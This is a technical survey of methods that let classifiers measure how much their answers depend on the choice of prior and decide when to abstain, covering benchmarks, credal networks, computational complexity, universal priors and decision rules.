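In their November 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on ImageNet and 26 on CIFAR-10, along with a single ordinary network as a baseline. They trained a pretrained 50-layer network further for ImageNet and an 18-layer network from scratch for CIFAR-10. Each method ranked the test pictures by its measure of total uncertainty, or the nearest equivalent if it had none, and rejected the most uncertain first. The scores are areas under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged over three runs.

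| Method | Networks to train | What varies within the set | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | Nothing | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 10 | Training randomness | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Ensemble, convex hull | 10 | Training randomness | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| Ensemble, class intervals | 10 | Training randomness | 0.930 | 0.997 |
| Well-fitting models | 10 | Starting bias and training randomness | 0.927 | 0.996 |
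| Bayesian network, one prior | 1 | Weights drawn from one posterior | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Bayesian networks, ten priors | 10 | Standard deviation of the prior | 0.934 | 0.988 |
| Decalibration | 1 | One class's logit at a time | 0.860 | 0.988 |

Only six of the 23 methods had a larger area than the single network on ImageNet, and ten of the 26 did on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble was the best or joint best on both, reducing the average error from 7.3% to 6.5% on ImageNet and from about 0.7% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10.

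Turning the ensemble into a set did not help with this task. The class intervals and the plain average came from the same ten trained networks, and the intervals' area was no larger on CIFAR-10 and slightly smaller on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues conclude that the method of building the ensemble matters more than the method of representing its uncertainty.

Using ten priors instead of one increased the area by 0.004 on ImageNet and 0.006 on CIFAR-10. This gain may come from using ten networks rather than from varying the prior, since going from one ordinary network to ten with the same prior increased the area by similar amounts, 0.008 and 0.004. On CIFAR-10, the ten Bayesian networks did worse than one ordinary network, possibly because priors as wide as 3.0 make training harder.

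The area also depends on accuracy itself, since the curve starts higher for a classifier that makes fewer errors. It does not show how many pictures change class when the prior changes, or how accurate the system is on them. De Campos and colleagues reported both for naive Bayes. The ten-prior networks would allow the same count, which would be more informative here than another area.

Ensemble members probably seldom disagree about the most probable class. Hofman and colleagues also tested a measure of spread that is zero whenever all members choose the same class, and it was zero for most pictures, including pictures of things absent from the training data. With the deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, this measure scored 0.80 at recognising unfamiliar pictures from a related collection, where 0.5 is chance, while a measure that uses the full probabilities scored 0.90. A system that abstained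 only when its ten networks disagreed about the most probable class would therefore answer many unfamiliar cases.

Training an ensemble on one graphics processor took about 25 hours for ImageNet and 5 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 3 hours and half an hour for a single network. Decalibration avoids this extra training time, but it had the smallest area of all 23 methods on ImageNet. It was also poor at detecting unfamiliar pictures after training on CIFAR-10, averaging about 0.60 on the more distant collections, compared with 0.95 for the class intervals. The paper that introduced decalibration found only a slight disadvantage on such a task, so the method's results may depend heavily on settings such as α.

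A second comparison, in Wang and Chau's *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), used only the spread to decide which cases to reject. The spread in their network comes from ambiguous labels. If 70% of people call a picture a cat, the network treats every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7 as possibly correct. These distributions form a contamination set like those used for priors, but around a label. One output layer learns from the worst distribution in the set and another from the best, and the distance between their predictions is the uncertainty score.

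They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with ten runs per method. In the table, "teacher labels" are the softened predictions of another network, and "smoothed labels" move 5% of each label's probability to the other classes. All figures are percentages. Rejecting cases at random would make the area equal to the accuracy without rejection.

| Method | Teacher labels: accuracy | Teacher labels: area | Smoothed labels: accuracy | Smoothed labels: area |
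|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chau's network | 77.2 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 72.7 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 93.8 |
| Decalibration | 71.0 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |

Decalibration's spread was almost useless with teacher labels but quite good with smoothed ones. A likely reason is that a fixed shift in the logit moves probabilities near 0.5 the most. With the shift of 0.236 from the earlier example, the interval is 0.08 wide for a class with a probability of 0.2, 0.12 wide at 0.5 and 0.04 wide at 0.9. Training on softened labels leads a network to give low probabilities even to classes it recognises well. If most of its top probabilities are below 0.5, the more confident predictions get the wider intervals, and the system rejects the wrong cases.

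Wang and Chau's own network did well in both settings, although its prior did not vary. A spread can therefore help find errors without measuring prior-dependence, and the scores in these experiments are evidence only that it helps find errors.

### Language models

A language model's prior comes from the text it was first trained on and the later training that shaped how it answers. Users can't change either, so a practical test is to state the prior in the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

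Suppose a prompt says that machine A makes 20% of a factory's bolts, machine B makes the rest, and a certain scratch is three times as common on bolts from A. The prompt then asks which machine probably made a scratched bolt. By Bayes' rule the answer is B, and it changes to A once A's share exceeds 25%. The tester asks the question with shares for A of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, several times each, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. A model that uses the stated share correctly switches from B to A between 20% and 30%, while one that answers A every time is using only the scratch.

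If the tester leaves the share out, the model's answers give an idea of the prior it supplies by itself. The tester makes the scratch more and more typical of A until the answer changes from B to A. If the answer changes when the scratch is four times as likely on a bolt from A as on one from B, the model is behaving as if A made a fifth of the bolts. For real questions, such as which disease explains a set of symptoms, an analyst could compare this implied prior with the range that experts consider reasonable.

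Framing needs a separate test, in which the tester swaps the order of the machines, writes "1 in 5" for 20%, or rewords the question. None of these changes affects the prior or the evidence, so a different answer shows inconsistency rather than prior-dependence. If rewording alone changes 10% of the answers, a similar rate of changes when the base rate changes is no evidence that the base rate had any effect.

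Even a perfect result covers only the priors stated in the prompt. A model can handle the bolts correctly and still rely on unmeasured frequencies from its training text when a question states no rate. Testing for that reliance would require retraining the model on different text.

A system can answer consistently across framings and still be wrong. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, discusses a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) about systems that give consistent answers to every paraphrase of a question. If such a system never abstains, it must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic. Ravikumar does not apply the theorem directly to current language models because they may not be that consistent.

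Some methods measure a language model's uncertainty without varying any prior. Semantic entropy, which Hofman and colleagues include in their package, generates several answers to one prompt, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. The answers vary because of random sampling, just as an ensemble's predictions vary because of random seeds. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains networks to assign degrees of belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, and extends this to language models, which predict such beliefs for each token (a word or piece of a word). The network learns the width of the resulting set under one prior.

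Another group of tests measures whether models decline to answer when they should. Ravikumar argues that the benchmarks used to rank models discourage abstaining. On a test with four options per question, such as MMLU, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining earns nothing. Ravikumar also cites an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) on 20 data sets, in which extra reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. When Jackson and colleagues (2025) deducted a point for each wrong answer and gave zero points for declining, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

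Tests of whether a model declines to answer do not measure whether its answers depend on a prior. A model can guess the date of a battle and give the same wrong date under every wording and every stated base rate. Another model may decline whenever it lacks the facts, but still give a confident diagnosis that would change if the disease were half as common.

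## What to do when the set of priors cannot be searched exactly

The exact tests for naive Bayes and model averages are fast because they use a known method for finding the worst prior for a class. Many other models have no such shortcut, and trying the priors one by one would take too long. The size of the set is a poor guide to how hard it is to search. Two comparisons are enough to test some infinite sets, but no known method can search certain other sets in reasonable time, even when a few dozen intervals are enough to describe them.

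### Counting corners

Checking the corners of a convex set of priors is enough to find the lower and upper probabilities, but a set with a short description can have a huge number of corners. If the analyst gives each of a model's k probabilities its own interval, the set has 2ᵏ corners, because each corner puts every probability at one end of its interval. Six intervals, as in the marmot study, give 64 corners, 20 give about a million, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a million corners per second would need 13 days for 40 intervals, and would have to repeat the search for each new case.

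The set of possible probability distributions for a single variable can have exponentially many corners. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a variable with m + 1 values, m of which have a probability of at most 1/(m + 1) each. The set has 2ᵐ corners, because each of the m values can have a probability of 0 or the maximum, and the remaining value takes up the rest. A linear programme doesn't have to list the corners because it works from the limits on the probabilities.

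An analyst can also skip most corners if the worst end of each interval doesn't depend on the other intervals. In the simpler version of the naive credal classifier, the analyst finds the lowest ratio for each feature separately and multiplies the results. With 40 features, this takes 40 small calculations instead of a trillion combined ones.

This shortcut fails when the probabilities interact. Suppose two switches are on with probabilities x and y, independently of each other, and both x and y are between 0.4 and 0.6. A system has to predict whether the switches are in the same position. The probability that they are is

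xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

Raising x makes this value smaller if y is 0.4 and larger if y is 0.6. The worst end of the interval for x therefore depends on y, so the analyst has to check combinations of endpoints. Here there are only four, and they give a range of 0.48 to 0.52.

### Asking whether another rule fits the data

Some very large sets of priors are easy to test. Suppose the labels contain no noise, so an unknown rule determines every case's label, and the analyst knows only which class of rules it belongs to. Let the set of priors contain every probability distribution over that class.

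A rule that gets any training label wrong has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero. The remaining rules all have a likelihood of one, so the data don't distinguish between them. If they all predict A for the new case, every posterior gives A a probability of 1 and the case is stable. If they disagree, a prior that puts nearly all its weight on a rule that predicts B leads to B, and another prior leads to A. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, calls the cases on which a class of rules disagrees the disagreement region of that class. The prior-dependent cases are therefore the disagreement region of the rules that fit the training data.

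To run the test with two labels, the analyst adds the new case to the training data with label A and checks whether any rule fits all the data, then does the same with label B. If some rule fits with A and none fits with B, the answer is A under every prior.

Suppose each rule classifies a case as positive if its measurement is at least t, for some unknown t. The highest negative case in the training data measures 3.1 and the lowest positive one 4.7. A new case at 5.2 is positive under every prior and one at 2.8 is negative, while the classification of a case at 3.9 depends on the prior. There are infinitely many rules and priors, but the check only compares the new measurement with 3.1 and 4.7. For rules that compare a weighted sum of many features with a threshold, the check is a linear programme with one constraint for each training case.

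The set of priors can learn here because the data eliminate wrong rules completely. In the earlier example of model averaging, no model's likelihood was zero, so a set that let every model's weight run from 0 to 1 could never learn. If 100 training cases are spread at random between 0 and 1, the gap around a threshold near the middle is about 0.02 wide on average, so the system abstains on about 2% of similar new cases. If the true rule is in the class, all the system's other answers are correct, because the true rule is one of the rules that agree.

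This guarantee doesn't depend on how the training cases were chosen. Heinzler studies an adversary who adds hand-picked but correctly labelled cases to random ones. The adversary can make the system abstain on the added cases, but can't make it give a wrong answer to a stable case.

A single wrong label can rule out the true rule. Suppose the true threshold is 4.5, and someone records a negative case at 4.0 as positive. The rules that still fit have thresholds between 3.1 and 4.0, so the system wrongly calls a case at 4.2 positive under every prior. Noisy labels therefore need a method that doesn't discard a rule after a single mismatch.

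Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applies the same idea to the last stage of a network, which turns a numerical representation of each case into a class. The rules are all the functions that fit the labels and don't change too fast from one case to another. Suppose a positive score means A, a labelled member of A must score at least 1, and the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. A case 1.5 units away from that member must then score at least 0.25, so every permitted function returns A. A case 3 units away could score −0.5, so the system abstains unless another labelled case settles the class. Loosening the limit on the rate of change is like widening a set of priors, because it permits more functions and leads to more abstentions.

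### Credal networks

Real models usually contain noise and many connected variables. A Bayesian network represents the variables as a graph, with arrows pointing to each variable from its "parents". Each variable also has a table, and each row gives its probabilities for one combination of the parents' values. Given its parents' values, a variable is independent of everything else that isn't downstream of it. A credal network has the same kind of graph but replaces each row with a set of probability distributions.

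*Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) gives the example of an American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When asked what they meant, the people who wrote the report gave odds ranging from 20:80 to 80:20. A credal network can include such a range, along with ranges for related events such as a regime change, a decision to invade and a military build-up. To use the network as a classifier, the analyst treats one variable as the class and the observed ones as features. The naive credal classifier is the special case in which each feature's only parent is the class.

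Even small networks have very many corners. In *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, da Rocha and Cozman (2002) describe a network with three parents and one child, each with three possible values. The child needs a set of probabilities for each of the 27 combinations of its parents' values, and each parent needs one set, which makes 30 sets. If each set has three corners, there are 3³⁰ combinations of corners, or about 206 trillion.

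The network's structure can reduce the number of combinations to check. In a network with two parents and one child, all three-valued and with five corners per set, there are 5¹¹ combinations, or about 49 million. But da Rocha and Cozman prove that if the child is observed and has no children of its own, only the lowest and highest probabilities of its observed value matter for each pair of parent values. This leaves 5 × 5 × 2⁹ combinations, or 12,800.

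The answer also depends on what "independent" means for sets of probabilities. There are two common definitions:

- Strong independence: every corner of the joint set is an ordinary Bayesian network, in which the usual independence relations hold exactly.
- Epistemic irrelevance: learning the value of one variable doesn't change the range of probabilities for another, though the probability may move within that range.

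With the two switches, strong independence implies that the probability of both being in the same position is between 0.48 and 0.52. If each switch is instead epistemically irrelevant to the other, the first could be on with probability 0.6 when the second is on and 0.4 when it is off. The probability of the same position can then be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

Whether a case is stable can depend on the definition of independence. In *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) give an example with four two-valued variables, in which the lower probability of one value is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance. Only 4/7 is above 1/2, so the case is stable under strong independence and prior-dependent under epistemic irrelevance. Strong independence is the natural choice for an analyst who thinks one of the priors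 is right but doesn't know which.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the input. A method is polynomial if its time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its cube. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if that evidence is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial method, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

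Problems in the class PP involve counting, such as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a formula. Deciding whether a probability in an ordinary Bayesian network exceeds a threshold is as hard as any problem in PP, because it can require adding up a huge number of combinations. Problems in the class NP^PP add a search in which checking each candidate takes a PP calculation. In a credal network, the candidates are the corners, and each corner is an ordinary Bayesian network. An NP^PP-complete problem belongs to NP^PP and is as hard as any problem in it.

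The table combines results from Mauá and Cozman's survey and the two papers by Mauá and colleagues. Trees and polytrees are graphs with no loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. Each variable has at most one parent in a tree but can have several in a polytree.

| Graph | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, probability of the class | Polynomial | Polynomial, same bounds |
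| Chain of hidden states with one reading each, probability of the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial, same bounds |
| Tree, three-valued variables | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree, two-valued variables | Polynomial | No polynomial method known in 2013 |
| Polytree, three-valued variables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

Under strong independence, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any tree of two-valued variables, but Mauá and colleagues proved in 2014 that it becomes NP-hard if just one variable has three values.

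The 2013 hardness proof for trees uses the partition problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 8 can be split this way because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. For any such list, Mauá and colleagues construct a tree with one branch per number. Finding the upper probability of a certain value requires choosing between two corners on each branch, and each choice corresponds to putting that number in one of the two groups. The upper probability reaches a certain level only if the sums can be made equal. A fast exact method for trees would therefore also be a fast way to solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

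These results assume that each variable has finitely many values and that each set of distributions has finitely many corners. They also assume that choosing a distribution from one set doesn't restrict the choice from another. This second assumption fails for Corani and Zaffalon's version of the naive credal classifier, where the same hidden observations affect several tables, so that version needs its own proof. Banning probabilities of zero doesn't make the hard problems easier.

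Mauá and Cozman report that testing whether a class survives maximality or E-admissibility is generally as hard as calculating a lower or upper probability. They mention one exception, a version of the naive credal classifier in which each feature can have one other feature as a parent in addition to the class. If all the features are observed, a polynomial-time algorithm finds every class that survives maximality.

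Hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't mean that every network is difficult. They also concern exact answers, and an approximate bound is often enough. If a method estimates A's lower probability at 0.53, with an error of at most 0.01, then A is more probable than its only rival under every prior. If the estimate were 0.504, the analyst would need to rerun the method with a smaller error.

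Whether a method can guarantee a maximum error depends on the network. For polytrees in general, no polynomial-time method can do so unless P = NP. Under strong independence, however, if there are fixed limits on the number of values per variable and on the treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, a method can keep the error below any chosen ε in time polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε. A tree of three-valued variables meets both conditions, so its bounds can be approximated this way even though they are hard to compute exactly. In 2014, Mauá and colleagues knew of no other guarantee for networks whose exact bounds are NP-hard to compute.

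Some of the difficulty would remain even with a single prior. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision-maker who knows the prior exactly but has only a program that simulates observations instead of a table of likelihoods. Liu proves that, if P ≠ PP, no polynomial-time method can always choose the best action unless one action is best in every state. This is true even if the program can produce only two observations, because their likelihoods may be too close to compare without an exact count.

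If the number of possible observations has a known polynomial limit, simulation can achieve a weaker goal. By running the program many times and counting the results, the decision-maker can very probably do almost as well on average as the best possible rule. An analyst who is unsure only about the class frequencies can reuse the same estimated likelihoods for every prior.

### Trying priors one at a time

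Suppose the analyst has only a program that accepts a prior and returns a class, and knows nothing about how the two are related. The analyst may then have to try all N priors in the set.

A method that can only test priors one by one must test all N to confirm that a case is stable. Suppose it stops after N − 1 priors, all of which returned A. The last prior might return A, which would make the case stable, or B, which would make it prior-dependent. The results so far are the same in both situations, so the method gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. Using earlier results to choose the next prior doesn't help, because those results are all A in both situations. If the set is infinite, no finite number of tests is enough.

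Choosing priors at random doesn't help much either. If exactly one of the N priors returns B, trying m different priors finds it with probability m/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires trying 95% of the set.

The proof no longer applies if the result for one prior provides information about others. Suppose only the prior for A is in doubt, and the analyst knows that any change in it changes A's posterior probability by at most twice as much. The analyst tries priors 0.01 apart. Every prior in between is within 0.005 of one of these, so its posterior is within 0.01 of a known value. If A's posterior probability is above 0.51 at every point tried, it is above 0.5 for every prior in between, and A is the most probable class throughout. But the number of priors to try grows quickly with the number of quantities varied. Twenty values for each of six quantities make 64 million combinations.

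Random trials are more useful for estimating how common disagreement is. If a share q of the priors returns a class other than A, the probability that n independent random trials all return A is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049. So if 300 trials all return A, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the priors disagree. Reducing the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

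If 300 priors drawn at random from the set all return class A, another prior in the set may still return B. When 1 prior in 10,000 returns B, 300 draws will miss it 97% of the time, even though the classification depends on the choice of prior.

Like the average over the priors, the share depends on the scale on which the analyst draws them. With evidence of 3 to 1 in favour of A and a prior for A between 0.05 and 0.5, drawing the prior evenly on the probability scale gives B in 44% of draws, while drawing it evenly on the log-odds scale gives B in 63%. A statement about "1% of the priors" therefore needs to specify the distribution the analyst drew them from, which is itself a prior over the priors.

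With many intervals, random draws from inside the set seldom come close to the corners, where the extreme probabilities are. The chance that a draw lands in the worst tenth of all six intervals is one in a million. An analyst who knows that the extremes occur at corners should draw random corners, or start from several of them and move one probability at a time to the other end of its interval whenever that lowers A's lead. Such a search often finds a worse prior than random draws do, but it can stop before it reaches the worst one.

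### Inner and outer approximations

Random trials and local searches examine only some of the priors, so they produce an inner approximation, a set of posteriors that is too small. Its lower probabilities can be too high and its upper probabilities too low. An ensemble would also be an inner approximation if its members were draws from reasonable posteriors, but the members of ordinary ensembles are not.

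An outer approximation is a set of posteriors that is larger than the true set. We get one by dropping a constraint that the true set satisfies. For example, the simpler version of the naive credal classifier does not account for the same hidden observations affecting several probabilities.

An inner approximation searches only part of the set of priors, so it can miss the prior that changes the answer and call a prior-dependent case stable. If it finds two priors that lead to different classes, the case is certainly prior-dependent. An outer approximation searches a larger set that contains the true one. If the same class wins throughout that larger set, the case is certainly stable, but the system may abstain needlessly when the only priors that change the answer lie outside the true set.

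Running both therefore sorts the cases into three groups. The table has two classes, and A is more probable under the analyst's main prior.

| Lower probability of A, inner | Lower probability of A, outer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.52 | Stable |
| 0.53 | 0.46 | Undecided |
| 0.47 | 0.41 | Prior-dependent |

The true lower probability always lies between the two bounds, so a case is undecided when 1/2 also lies between them. More computation can narrow the gap and settle some of these cases. A system that treats the rest as prior-dependent will never label a prior-dependent case stable, though it will abstain on some stable ones.

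Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, test a fast inner approximation for credal networks. An exact method that combines the sets one variable at a time can produce more and more corners. Removing points that aren't corners helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the number stays small. The approximation therefore repeatedly replaces the two closest corners with their midpoint until only k corners are left. Each midpoint lies inside the old set, so the set can only shrink.

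The method was compared with exact answers on 378 randomly generated networks. The table also includes ApproxLP, an older method that replaces the problem with a series of linear programmes.

| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Speed compared with the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 corners | 0.0011 | 87 times as fast |
| At most 5 corners | 0.0045 | 147 times as fast |
| ApproxLP | 0.0058 | 32 times as fast |

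These errors would change the verdict only for cases very close to a tie. But the comparison needed exact answers, so the networks had at most ten variables with two or three values each. The results don't show how large the errors are in networks too big to solve exactly, where an approximation would be most useful. Some errors may also be larger than the typical 0.0011, so the analyst can't turn the inner approximation into an outer one by adding that amount.

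Cozman, de Campos and colleagues (2004), in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments*, obtain outer and inner bounds from the same calculation. Credal networks are difficult because they involve products of unknown probabilities, such as xy in the example with the switches. Their method replaces each product with a new variable, which makes the problem a linear programme. The new variable doesn't have to equal the product, so the programme searches a larger set and gives an outer bound. If a solution also satisfies the original equations, it belongs to the original set and gives an inner bound.

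The switches illustrate a crude version of this method. The probability that they are in the same position is 1 − x − y + 2xy. Since x and y are between 0.4 and 0.6, their product is between 0.16 and 0.36. If we replace xy with a new variable that can take any value in that range, whatever x and y are, the bounds on the probability are 0.12 and 0.92, which are almost useless. If we halve the intervals for x and y and solve the four smaller problems, the bounds become 0.30 and 0.72. Further cuts bring them closer to the true bounds of 0.48 and 0.52. Cozman and colleagues add constraints that tie the new variables to the products, so their bounds start out tighter.

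In their experiments on upper probabilities, the average gap between the inner and outer bounds was 0.3% for dense networks of ten three-valued variables and 2.6% for networks of 37. The method failed on a few of the larger networks and on half of the dense networks of ten four-valued variables. Faster computers would raise these limits, but the number of products still grows quickly with the number of values.

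Epistemic irrelevance gives another outer approximation, because it allows every distribution that strong independence allows. Its bounds are therefore at least as wide. On a tree of three-valued variables, an analyst who assumes strong independence can run the polynomial-time method for epistemic irrelevance and accept the answer if the case is stable under the resulting bounds. According to *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), these bounds may be too wide to be useful in practice. In the four-variable example, this approach would abstain on a case that is stable under strong independence.

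### Priors over all programs

A universal prior is an attempt to avoid choosing a set of models at all. It covers every pattern that a computer program can produce and gives more weight to patterns with short programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the prior weight of a string of zeros and ones, b, as

λ(b) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

where the sum covers the minimal programs whose output starts with b ("minimal" means that no shorter opening part of the program already produces b). Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, the system compares the weights of the two possible continuations.

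A program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose the data are ten zeros and we consider only two programs, "print zeros forever" and "print ten zeros, then ones". Both fit the data perfectly, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. If the first takes 10 bits in one language and the second takes 16, the first has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight, and the next symbol is 0 with 98% probability. If the lengths are swapped in another language, the next symbol is 1 with 98% probability.

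If the set contains every universal prior, a system that uses the whole set will always abstain, because the prediction of the next symbol depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that mixing a universal prior with any computable rule gives another universal prior. Suppose we give 99% of the weight to the rule "ten zeros, then ones" and 1% to an ordinary universal prior. After ten zeros, the mixture gives at least 99% probability to a 1. If we use the rule "zeros forever" instead, it gives at least 99% to a 0. We can build two such priors for any data of any length.

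Limiting the set of languages makes learning possible, but we again have to choose how wide to make the set. Suppose translating a program from any language in the set to another adds at most c bits. Changing the language can then change the odds between two continuations by a factor of at most 2^(2c). With c = 10, that factor is about a million, so once the odds under one language exceed that factor, the same continuation is more likely under all of them.

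Defenders of universal priors reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. Neth explains that different universal priors almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. For a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the language changes the upper bound on the total number of errors only by a constant. But this constant can be large, and long-run results don't help with a classification that someone needs now.

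The reply is also limited to prediction, where the system sees the correct answer whatever it does. Leike and Hutter study an agent whose actions affect what it observes. They construct a universal prior under which the agent expects never to receive reward again if it departs from a given course of action. As long as the agent expects a reasonable reward from following that course, it never departs from it, and so never gets evidence that departing would not end its reward.

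Universal priors are also impossible to compute. A computer can search for short programs that produce the data and improve its estimate of λ(b) as it finds more of them. But Neth points out that estimates of the prediction, which is a ratio of two such weights, don't necessarily get closer to the right value at every step. They reach it eventually, but nobody can tell when. An analyst who stops the search therefore has no error bound and can't use the result as an inner or outer approximation.

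Computable approximations also don't have to converge with each other. For any computable prior, we can work out its prediction at each step and write down the opposite, which produces a sequence that the prior never learns. The prior gives this sequence a probability of zero, even though a computer can generate it and a universal prior should therefore learn it.

Different approximations can fail on different sequences. After a thousand zeros, a prior that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next symbol is 0, while a prior that put some weight on "zeros forever" gives a probability close to 1. Neth uses a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) to show that, when one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement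 as they are updated on the same evidence.

An analyst could force the approximations to converge by admitting only those that rule out the same sequences. But this means assuming that certain computable patterns will never occur, and universal priors were meant to avoid such assumptions.

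## Deciding whether to answer, offer several classes or abstain

Given the lower and upper probabilities for a case, the system may abstain for two reasons. The most probable class may change with the prior, or it may be the same under every prior but have too low a probability.

### Combining the two reasons

For two classes, Corani and Antonucci describe a rule under which the system abstains if the case is prior-dependent, or if the lower probability of the most probable class is below 1 − d, where d is the loss from abstaining. This threshold comes from Chow's rule. With d = 0.2, it is 0.8.

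| Posterior probability of A | Effect of the prior | Worst-case cost of answering A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (single prior) | Not tested | 0.16 | Answer A |
| 0.82 to 0.86 | Stable | 0.18 | Answer A |
| 0.72 to 0.93 | Stable | 0.28 | Abstain |
| 0.45 to 0.90 | Prior-dependent | 0.55 | Abstain |

In the third row, A is the most probable class under every prior, but under some the chance of an error is above 20%. An analyst with a single prior would answer or abstain depending on the prior. If the set includes that prior, the combined rule abstains whenever the single-prior rule does, because a class's lower probability cannot exceed its posterior probability under that prior.

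When d is below 0.5, comparing the lower probability with 1 − d is enough, because any case that passes this test is also stable.

Requiring only stability is weaker than the combined rule. Fuchs, Kalinke and Böhm (2024), in *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option*, study training data in which annotators gave some cases several candidate labels. Their system answers if one class rules out all the others by interval dominance. In one example, a new case has three neighbours, labelled "1", "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". Class 1 has a lower probability of 5/8 and no other class can exceed 2/8, so the system answers. With d = 0.2, the combined rule would abstain because 5/8 is below 0.8. Fuchs and colleagues also show that their system can accept a class with a probability below one half.

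### Minimising the worst-case expected cost

The threshold on the lower probability follows from minimising the worst-case expected cost. With the costs in Chow's rule, answering A has an expected cost of one minus its posterior probability. This is highest under the prior that makes A least probable, so the worst-case costs are

answering A: 1 − (lower probability of A)

abstaining: d

Choosing the class with the highest lower probability gives the smallest worst-case expected loss of any single-class answer. That loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining if the lower probability is at least 1 − d. Decision theorists call this approach Γ-maximin, which *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) defines as choosing the action with the best worst-case expected utility.

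With three or more classes and an abstention loss d above 0.5, minimising the worst-case expected loss can mean answering a case whose most probable class depends on the prior. Suppose d is 0.6 and two priors lead to posteriors of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.42, 0.45, 0.13) for A, B and C. Answering A has an expected loss of at most 0.58, which is less than the loss from abstaining, even though B is more probable under the second prior. Corani and Antonucci leave problems with more than two classes to future research. An analyst with such a problem has to decide whether disagreement among the priors is itself a reason to abstain or matters only through its effect on the loss.

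The derivation also works when some errors are more serious than others. If missing a disease has a loss of 5 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the worst-case expected loss of answering "healthy" is 5 times the upper probability of disease. The system should answer "healthy" only if that upper probability is at most 0.04.

Unequal losses can also make abstaining a poor response to ambiguity. Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, study a classifier that picks one of two classes by the sign of a score. Sometimes the data only narrow the score to an interval containing both positive and negative values. They compare actions by regret, the extra loss relative to the best action if the sign were known. In an ambiguous case, abstaining is optimal only if its worst-case regret is no larger than that of choosing either class.

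Horowitz and Lee give the example of an employer deciding whether to call an applicant for an interview. Suppose the loss is 1 for interviewing an unsuitable applicant, 5 for rejecting a good one, 2 for putting the application on hold and 0 for a correct decision. For an ambiguous applicant, the worst-case regret is 1 for calling, 5 for rejecting and 2 for waiting, so calling is better than waiting. If the employer cannot wait, Horowitz and Lee derive a rule that chooses at random, in this case calling with probability 5/6. The expected regret is then 5/6 whether or not the applicant is suitable.

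### What the worst case gives up

The worst-case rule doesn't take into account how plausible each prior is. In the case where the probability ranges from 0.72 to 0.93, suppose the analyst thinks that either the prior that gives 0.72 or the one that gives 0.93 is right. Answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining unless the prior that gives 0.72 has more than a 62% chance of being right. The rule requires abstaining even if the analyst puts that chance at 1%. If the true probability is 0.93, abstaining on 1,000 such cases gives a total loss of 200, while answering them would give a loss of about 70.

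Applying the rule to each case separately can also be too cautious because it may assume a different prior each time. Suppose class A makes up between 20% and 40% of the population. In one case the evidence favours A by 12 to 1, and in another it favours B by 2 to 1. The first case gives A a probability of 0.75 to 0.89, and the second gives B the same range. With d = 0.2, the system abstains on both, for a total loss of 0.40. But the low end for A requires A's share to be 20%, while the low end for B requires it to be 40%, and it cannot be both. Under any single share in the range, answering both cases has a total expected loss of at most 0.36, so abstaining on both is worse whichever prior is right.

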